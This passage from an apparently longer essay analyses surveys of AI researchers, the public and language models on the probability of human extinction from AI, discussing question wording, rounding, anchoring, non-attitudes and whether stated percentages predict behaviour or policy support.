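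| Version | 2022 respondents | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 respondents | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | | | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity, so answers to the question about control should be no higher than answers to the general question. But in both years, the median answer to the question about control was twice the median answer to the general one.

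Rounding explains most of this. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 47% of respondents in 2023 gave at least 10% in answer to the general question, and 51% did so for the question about control. The general question's median was 5%, so at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less, and at most about 3% chose anything between 5% and 10%. With so few answers in between, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents give 10% or more. The difference of about four points between the two questions was enough to double the median, and it could be due to chance in samples of this size.

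The means are stronger evidence that the wording matters. If it made no difference, a gap as large as the 3.2 points in 2023 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and the gap in 2022 was in the same direction. So the question about control probably produces higher answers, but by about a fifth rather than by half or more. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to picture, as it did when YouGov asked Americans about nuclear weapons. Some researchers may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* people couldn't control AI, a probability that should be much higher.

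Adding the 100-year limit made little difference. The median stayed at 5%, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%. This makes sense if they expect any danger to come fairly soon, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

These figures are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". AI has progressed much faster than these researchers expected since they answered, especially in mathematics, so their views on extinction may have changed.

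### Larger effects in the same survey

Everyone who took the survey also had to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The question told them to assume such machines would exist, and "extremely bad" could include outcomes other than extinction, so the answers for that option should, if anything, have been higher than those in the table. The median was again 5%, but the mean in 2023 was only 9%.

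People who have no idea can easily type 50 in a single box, but many won't give 50 points to one outcome when they have to divide 100 among five. This would lower the mean without changing the median. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same five-outcome question had a mean of 14% in 2022, close to the 15.7% for the general question about extinction.

Wording had a much clearer effect on predicted dates. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of outperforming people at every task. The other half gave the chance that this would happen within given numbers of years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

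The researchers also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference seems to justify a gap of 69 years.

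Another 196 people, about 7% of the respondents, gave at least one set of answers in which an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. People familiar with mathematics can evidently make the same mistakes with time horizons as members of the public.

### Could the researchers' 5% mean something much smaller?

AI Impacts has not tested the change in question format that lowered the public's median from 2% to 1 in 30 million. All its extinction questions asked for percentages, without examples of rare events. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to AI researchers, though they think quantitative training might reduce it. No published survey seems to have tried the 1-in-X format on experts.

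In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives several reasons to doubt that the 5% stands for a tiny number. One is that someone whose true guess is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. This seems sensible, but the public's median for extinction from any cause was also 5%, and it fell to a tiny number when the Forecasting Research Institute asked again.

Grace also argues that the many answers well above 5% can't all be confused attempts to write a tiny number. That is probably true, but it supports the mean more than the median. In 2023, 53% of the researchers who got the general question answered below 10%. If all of them had answered one in a million instead, and the other answers stayed the same, the median would fall to one in a million, while the mean would fall by only a percentage point or two. The same change would leave the median for the question about control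 at 10% or more, because just over half of those respondents answered at least 10%.

Another argument is that people who think about extinction for long enough will come across other rare events, and should then lower their estimates if the effect is real. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a higher median estimate (9%) than those who had thought little about them (5%). But people who are worried about AI have more reason to think about it, as the survey's paper acknowledges, so we can't tell from this difference how thinking changes an estimate. A better test would be to add a 1-in-X version of the question to the next survey and assign it at random, like the other versions.

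### Does asking about extinction inflate the answers?

Some AI researchers object to the question. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that many of the survey's questions take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he declined to take part after reading them. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

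Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. AI Impacts adds that its invitation didn't mention risk, and that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction. Researchers who had thought little about the subject also gave a median estimate of 5%, so the result doesn't depend on worried people being more likely to respond.

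This is a good answer to the suspicion that the wrong people took part, but a weaker one to Dietterich and van Erven, because a question can raise the estimates of people who weren't worried beforehand. Someone who has never considered extinction still has to give a number, and answering 0% would mean ruling it out.

AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, and some researchers mentioned such outcomes in their written comments. Headlines that gave AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity therefore overstated the researchers' answers.

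### Letting researchers name their own worries

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London instead asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, and only 3.4% concerned existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%) were all more common. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking experts for the probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain their views are.

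The team also wrote an article for a general audience, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". The subtitle goes too far, because each person could name only their greatest worry. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction, but thinks AI is certain to spread misinformation, could reasonably write "misinformation". Despite the headlines about the two surveys, AI Impacts' respondents had much the same priorities when they rated eleven dangers in 2023. False information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

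The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although AI Impacts' question covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment. Together, the three categories make up at most 8.4%, and probably less, because one answer could belong to several. Even so, the open question shows that few AI researchers think of extinction first, which can't be inferred from a median of 5%.

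AI Impacts got answers from only 15% of the researchers it contacted, after offering them $50 each. The London team, which didn't pay participants, got 4,260 usable responses, from about 4% of the authors on its mailing list. Its reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey.

Experts can also seem worried or relaxed depending on which statement they are asked about. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. These answers are compatible, because a danger can be overstated and still deserve attention.

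The order in which experts place risks can also depend on whether they pick their top concerns or rate each risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked their three greatest concerns from a list of 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth, but it came twentieth when experts rated severity. Some of this difference may be due to who answered, because experts rated only the risks they specialised in but could choose their top concerns from the whole list.

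### Did earlier estimates anchor the XPT's experts?

Participants in the XPT had background material that included seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI. A critic of the tournament noticed that four of the seven were exactly 5%, and suspected that the experts had been reluctant to give a number far from that. The AI specialists' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3%.

Anchoring could also have held some estimates down. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, thought many others had taken Toby Ord's 10% as the pessimists' view and hadn't wanted to seem even more extreme.

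The main reply is that the specialists held views about AI before they opened the material. Many of them probably came from the same circles as the people who had produced the earlier estimates, so they might have given similar numbers without seeing the list. Apart from two far lower answers, their estimates also ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, which doesn't look like the result of everyone being drawn towards one figure. The superforecasters had the same material but a much lower median, although the critic thought this showed that they were better at resisting an anchor.

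An anchor matters most to people without a firm opinion, so it probably affected some participants and not others. The institute could have measured the effect by showing the list to a random half of them only after their first forecasts.

### When a percentage isn't a probability

Experts' answers can also be misunderstood, even when they answer the question properly. In its first report on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI would outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks.

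The question asked the panel what percentage of LEAP's panellists would say, in December 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened, not how likely that scenario was. An expert who sees no chance of rapid progress, but expects 20% of the panel to judge that it happened, should answer 20%. Similarly, a candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win.

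Readers pointed this out in November 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. But some experts may have skimmed the question and given their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the 23% averages answers to two different questions. LEAP's later questions about disasters caused by AI don't have this problem, because the institute asked directly how likely the disasters were.

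### Language models and the conventional answer

In November 2026 Kauk, a psychologist, put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and reported the answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk asked each model several times for a probability between 0 and 1, a range, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

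| | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 241 language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models' answers were much closer together than the researchers', and newer models' answers were closer together than older models'. This agreement doesn't make 10% more likely to be right, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, including published surveys and arguments about AI risk, so the 241 answers are far from independent. The models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources 18% of the time. Kauk thinks the 10% plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies train models to respond.

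The models didn't simply repeat the survey's best-known result of 5%. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. The instructions may also have raised the models' estimates, since they described four ways AI could cause a disaster, and spelling out causes tends to raise people's estimates. The researchers saw no such list. Kauk used only one English prompt, so nobody knows how much the models' answers depend on it.

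Still, the close agreement suggests that the question now has a conventional answer, somewhere between 5% and 10%. A number in this range sounds serious but not extreme, and anyone who has read about the subject will have seen it before. A convention would explain why Ord and the two Anthropic employees chose 10%, even though their estimates cover very different periods.

It might also explain why the researchers' answers have been so stable. Their median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. But the question about outcomes had no deadline, so a researcher could consistently believe that the danger would come sooner without being any more likely. A different survey in 2019 asked similar researchers about the same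 five outcomes, and Grace and colleagues report that its median was only 2%, so the convention can't have been very strong then.

Repetition of other people's estimates can't explain every answer of 5% either. The median was also 5% among researchers who had discussed the subject a few times at most, and they are unlikely to have known what anyone else had said. They may have picked a round number, as many members of the public seem to. A survey could help separate the two explanations by asking people whether they remember seeing a published estimate, then comparing the answers of those who do with those who don't.

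## What do these estimates measure?

It is even less clear what members of the public mean by a percentage than what AI researchers mean, some of whom may say 5% because it is a familiar round number. A respondent's number could be a belief that guides their choices, as when someone who expects rain takes an umbrella, or an admission that they have no idea. Respondents could also be using the only scale the survey offers to express worry about AI or distrust of the companies building it. Or they could have had no view until they were asked, and made up an answer.

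These possibilities lead to different predictions:

| If the number is | Asked again months later | Asked in a new format | Links to other answers and to actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief | Much the same, unless something has happened | Much the same | People with higher numbers act differently and support costlier precautions |
| An admission of ignorance | Another 50%, or "don't know" | Near the middle of whatever scale is on offer | Weak |
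| A feeling | Similar, since temperament changes slowly | A different number, but the same people at the top | Strong links to other worries about AI and to distrust |
| Made up on the spot | Often quite different | A different number | Weak, except with recent news and earlier questions |

### When stated probabilities predict behaviour

Economists used to ignore answers like these. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, recalls that economics students learned to believe "what people do, not what they say". Since about 1990, economists have increasingly asked people for the chance that they will lose their job, become a victim of crime or live to a certain age, and have used the answers to predict what people do. As early as 1966, the economist F. Thomas Juster found that people's stated probability of buying a car predicted purchases better than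 whether they said they intended to buy one. *Measuring Subjective Expectations in Developing Countries*, a review of surveys, finds that people there can generally answer such questions and that their answers help to predict behaviour.

Economists need these answers because actions alone don't reveal what people believe. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) gives the example of a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who offers half may care about fairness, or may be selfish and expect the other player to refuse anything less. Manski works through six combinations of motives and expectations, and four of them lead to an even split.

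People have more experience to draw on when they estimate their chance of losing a job than when they estimate the chance of human extinction. They know a lot about their own employer, and most have seen friends or relatives lose work. Some economists have compared ordinary decision-makers to an expert pool player, who can predict where a ball will go without knowing any physics. Manski objects that the pool player has had plenty of practice in an environment that doesn't change. Nobody has had any practice at predicting human extinction. That is a reason to doubt the accuracy of people's estimates, but only a weak reason to doubt their sincerity, because a belief can guide someone's choices even if it is badly wrong.

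### Why do so few voters who expect extinction make AI a priority?

The Argument's June 2026 poll can be used to compare people's stated beliefs with their priorities. Jain reports that 27% of voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of voters said extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% said it was likely and also named AI. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but at most about one in nine of those who thought extinction likely can have put AI in their top two.

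This seems very strange if "likely" means more likely than not. One explanation is that people think they can't do anything about it. A voter who thinks extinction is unavoidable, or that no politician would prevent it, might as well choose health care or the cost of living. Elsey and Moss (2023) offer a similar explanation in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* for why Americans worried so little about AI in their daily lives. They suggest that people may feel they have more control over problems like losing a job, and so spend more time thinking about how they would adapt. But about half of Americans favoured a pause in AI development when Politico asked in September 2026, so helplessness can't be the whole explanation.

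Another reply is that people care less about distant events. Suppose someone discounts future losses by 3% a year, a rate economists often use. A loss 70 years away then counts for about an eighth as much as one today, so a 50% chance of extinction in 70 years counts for about as much as a 6% chance of extinction today, which would still be an enormous risk. Discounting at this rate therefore can't explain the low priority, although many people discount more steeply or care little about what happens after their own children have died.

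The question about issues also allows only two answers, and people may choose the problems that seem most urgent. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Americans explained why they disagreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Of those who disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% said humans would keep control of AI. Others wrote that AI wasn't yet a threat, often adding that other dangers were more imminent. People can evidently think a risk is real and still give it low priority.

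Jain and a colleague argue that the danger "stays theoretical" for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened. Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania offer some support for this. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to building data centers locally rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026, while Americans' broader views of AI hardly changed. A proposed building near someone's home gives them something definite to oppose. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) makes the related argument that warnings about extinction won't create the public movement needed to reduce the risk.

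### Would anyone behave differently?

People's private behaviour is another possible test. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), an essay on an Oxford ethics blog, discusses an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people worldwide said the end of the world was near. About 8% named December of that year. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans that they expected never to repay. A loan is a good test because the borrower, unlike someone who bets on the end of the world, gets the money before it happens. The essay suggests that some people enjoy such predictions more than they fear them.

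But this test only works for extreme estimates. If someone gives a 15% chance of extinction by 2100 and spreads the risk evenly, the chance over the next 30 years is about 6%. They have almost as much reason to save for retirement as anyone else, so someone who sincerely believes the 15% would probably behave much the same as someone who made it up. A person who expects AI to kill everyone by 2030 should probably stop paying into a pension, and a survey could check whether such people do.

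### How much of the answer is worry or distrust?

The answers seem to partly reflect a general feeling about AI. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 396 American voters and 118 AI experts in October 2023 to rate the likelihood of 18 possible harms from AI on sliders from 0 to 100%. The harms ranged from discrimination to human extinction, all within "the next decade or two". Voters who thought one harm was likely often gave high estimates for quite different kinds too, such as a financial meltdown and the collapse of civilisation. The experts treated these harms as more independent of one another.

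A general dislike of AI would produce this pattern among voters. So would a belief that AI will soon be very powerful, since powerful AI could cause many kinds of harm. Some people may also set every slider higher than others do.

Voters and experts both rated existential harms as more severe than economic and ethical ones but less likely. If the sliders had only recorded how frightening each prospect felt, extinction should have scored near the top. People apparently separated, at least roughly, how bad an outcome would be from how likely it was.

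Some people also give high estimates without feeling very worried. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that half of American adults would put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 15% or more, while 68% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. At least 18% must therefore be in both groups. In the April poll, Elsey and Moss found that worry was more strongly linked to whether people expected AI to do net harm than to whether they expected extinction. These results suggest that the extinction estimate is not just another way of expressing daily worry.

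Distrust may explain more of the answers. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They combined four statements into a measure of perceived risk: that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that it might harm the respondent, people in the US and future generations. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the extinction answer was part of a broader view of AI as dangerous. The measure had a correlation of −0.39 with trust in AI companies and −0.43 with trust in AI systems. (A correlation of 1 or −1 means that two answers move together perfectly, in the same or in opposite directions, and 0 means no relationship.)

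*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds a similar link. It estimates that people who consider current regulation too weak have a 59.8% chance of being strongly concerned that AI could become uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% for those who consider regulation appropriate. Weak regulation would be a good reason to think AI could get out of control, so the link doesn't show that these people are only expressing distrust of the authorities.

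Explaining poll answers as feelings can go too far. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Axios notes that research suggests a smaller share of jobs lost, and sees suspicion and fatalism in the answers. But if only about 0.3% of workers had lost their jobs to AI, and each respondent knew 100 workers, about 27% of respondents would know at least one who had. The 27% therefore doesn't show that respondents were mistaken, though they may well be wrong about why their friends lost their jobs.

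### Non-attitudes and answers from the top of the head

Political scientists have long known that people will give opinions they didn't have before the interview. In one experiment, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act", a law the researchers had invented. Elsey and Moss worry that questions about human extinction from AI could likewise produce "pseudo-opinions", because the subject is complicated and new to most people.

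In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "non-attitudes". Converse compared the survey answers that the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, answers from four years apart matched about as well as those from two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers should have matched less well over the longer period. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions while most of the others answered more or less at random. Christopher Achen later argued that vague questions could produce the same result among people who did have opinions.

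John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), proposed that most people have many thoughts about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer survey questions based on whichever ones come to mind. Someone asked about AI might think of a film about killer robots one day and a helpful chatbot the next, and the two answers could be far apart even though each reflects something the person really thinks. Answers should also shift with the news, because it affects what people think of first.

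The Annenberg surveys give some idea of how stable views of AI are. They interviewed 1,241 people twice, in February or March 2026 and again in June or July, and compared each person's answers.

| Question | Correlation after four months |
|---|---|
| How much people had heard about AI | 0.56 |
| How often they had used AI in the past month | 0.66 |
| AI's expected effect on the US over ten years | 0.64 |
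| Support for new data centers in their area | 0.55 |

If some people had fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random, the correlation would roughly equal the share of people with fixed opinions. The correlation of 0.64 would then mean that roughly 64% had a settled view of AI's effect on the country. It is equally possible that nearly everyone had a view but expressed it somewhat differently each time. The 0.64 looks fairly good beside the 0.66 for how often people used AI, a question about their own behaviour. But it comes from only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, presumably because the rest weren't sure in at least one of the interviews. Including people without an opinion would make views look less settled.

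None of these questions was about extinction. Answers about extinction are probably less stable, since people have more experience with AI's effects on work and everyday life than with anything like extinction. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people for a percentage twice, in the same format, several months apart. If they asked a third time, they could also use Converse's method to tell a gradual change of mind from random variation.

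### Asking again within minutes

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test over a much shorter period. Around 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read an argument about the danger, and then answered again. In the main round of 500, 65% kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

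The 65% isn't strong evidence of a settled belief, because people could remember what they had said a few minutes earlier. People who used a slider changed their answers more often, probably because it is hard to move a slider to exactly the same place twice. Those who chose from buttons gave lower first estimates, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem more acceptable.

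AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, whose only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it was among the three worst at raising estimates. One person found an argument quite compelling and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. These responses don't look like careful revisions of a belief.

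The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included experts' estimate of around a 5% chance of extinction, which was lower than the respondents' median of 11%. As a commenter suggested, some people may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' number. That could be anchoring or a sensible response to learning what experts think.

### One evening at Harvard

The Harvard audience survey of March 2026 measured how much an hour of discussion changed estimates among people interested in the subject. Kestin and Soares asked the same question before and after a 13-minute talk by Soares, a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments, and questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

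The median rose from about 50% to about 70%. Participants chose from seven bins, and the median moved up only one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, if we count everyone at the midpoint of their bin. Most participants (61%) chose the same bin both times, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down.

| How much people had heard about the arguments before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
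|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who had heard less about the subject changed their estimates more. This fits Zaller's theory, since people with few existing thoughts about AI extinction would mostly have the evening's arguments in mind when they answered again. But sensible people with real beliefs would also behave this way, because new arguments should matter more to people who haven't heard them. The fall among self-described experts came from just two people. A follow-up survey a few months later would help distinguish these explanations, since an answer based on whatever was fresh in people's minds should fade more than a belief they had thought through.

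Only 17% of participants were very or completely confident in their first answer. The median fell in a bin labelled "roughly a coin flip", an obvious choice for anyone who used fifty-fifty to mean "I don't know". After the event, 28% were very or completely confident, and confidence rose most among people who had known little about the subject.

The audience was self-selected, and some may have felt they should give a higher number after the talk, although their answers were anonymous. Because the question assumed that AI development would be largely unimpeded, someone who thought governments would almost certainly step in could give 70% and still think extinction unlikely.

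### Do estimates predict support for regulation?

If people's estimates are beliefs that guide choices, those who give higher numbers should be more willing to accept limits on AI. Bullock and colleagues found that their measure of perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI development and 0.64 with support for banning some advanced AI. The link remained strong after they controlled for trust, age, politics and other differences between people.

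However, only one of the four statements in that measure mentioned extinction, and respondents agreed or disagreed instead of giving a probability. The link could come mostly from the other statements, such as the one about harm to future generations. People also answered all the questions in one sitting, so a passing mood could have affected their views of both the risk and regulation.

The April 2023 poll allows a more direct comparison between expecting extinction and worrying about AI. Elsey and Moss found that support for a pause in some AI research was higher among people who worried more and among people who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely. Each link held after controlling for the other, so the extinction question measured something that the worry question missed. Neither answer was reliably linked to support for a regulator like the one for food and drugs. About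 70% of people wanted such a regulator, and many of them may simply have wanted AI products to be safe and work properly.

That poll measured the likelihood of extinction in words, and it is unclear whether percentages predict policy views any better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked voters for percentages and also whether AI development should speed up or slow down. They report that voters gave higher estimates than experts and preferred slower progress, but this comparison between groups doesn't show whether voters with higher estimates were more likely to want a slowdown. The team has published its anonymised data, so another researcher could check this fairly easily.

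Even a strong belief in extinction may not lead to support for prevention. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) found that a third of Americans believe the world will end within their lifetime, and that beliefs about the end of the world help predict whether people would support extreme action against global threats. But Billet told DW that people who expect a utopia after the apocalypse, and expect to help bring it about, can tolerate threats that would distress others.

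People can also support action without giving a high estimate. Before the Harvard event, 93% of participants agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, and 43% put the risk below 40%. At least 36% must therefore have held both views, which are compatible.

### What the answers can be used for

Most people probably have some sense of how dangerous AI is, but no number in mind until they answer a survey. This would explain why their views on extinction are consistent with their other views of AI and their support for a pause, while their numbers change so much with the format of the question. Some respondents surely have a considered estimate, and others have no view. The same percentage can therefore mean different things from different people, and how much that matters depends on how the estimates are used.

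Changes in the average estimate can be informative even if people don't hold firm beliefs. If people answer based on whatever comes to mind, a rise in the average can show that more alarming thoughts about AI are coming to mind than before, as long as the question and scale stay the same. However, random answers make real changes look smaller. If 36% of people answer at random and the concerned share of the rest rises by 10 points, the survey will show a rise of only about 6 points.

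Ranking the threats is useful if the answers reflect beliefs or feelings, because an answer scale that raises or lowers the number for AI will probably do much the same to the number for nuclear war. But a ranking based on feelings shows which threats people dread most, which may not be the ones they think most likely. If people have no idea and write the same small number for every threat, their answers don't rank the threats.

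An estimate that expresses a feeling is as good evidence of public concern as one that expresses a belief. A government that wants to know whether people fear AI, or distrust the companies building it, doesn't need them to have calculated a probability. But it would do better to ask about fear and distrust directly, because a percentage is a confusing way to express either.

People who don't know are also worth counting. Manski suggests letting respondents give a range of probabilities. An answer of "anywhere from 0 to 80%" describes a person's uncertainty much better than a forced answer of 40%. A survey could report how many people gave very wide ranges, alongside the median of the others.

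Using the number in a risk calculation requires much more. Respondents must have a definite belief, the survey must record it faithfully, and the belief must be reasonably accurate. The public's median estimates for AI extinction range from 1 in 30 million to 15%, which is far too wide a spread to use in such a calculation. A government could still use people's estimates to predict which policies they would support, since a mistaken belief can influence a vote as much as a correct one. But someone would first have to show that the percentages predict support better than a simple question about worry does.
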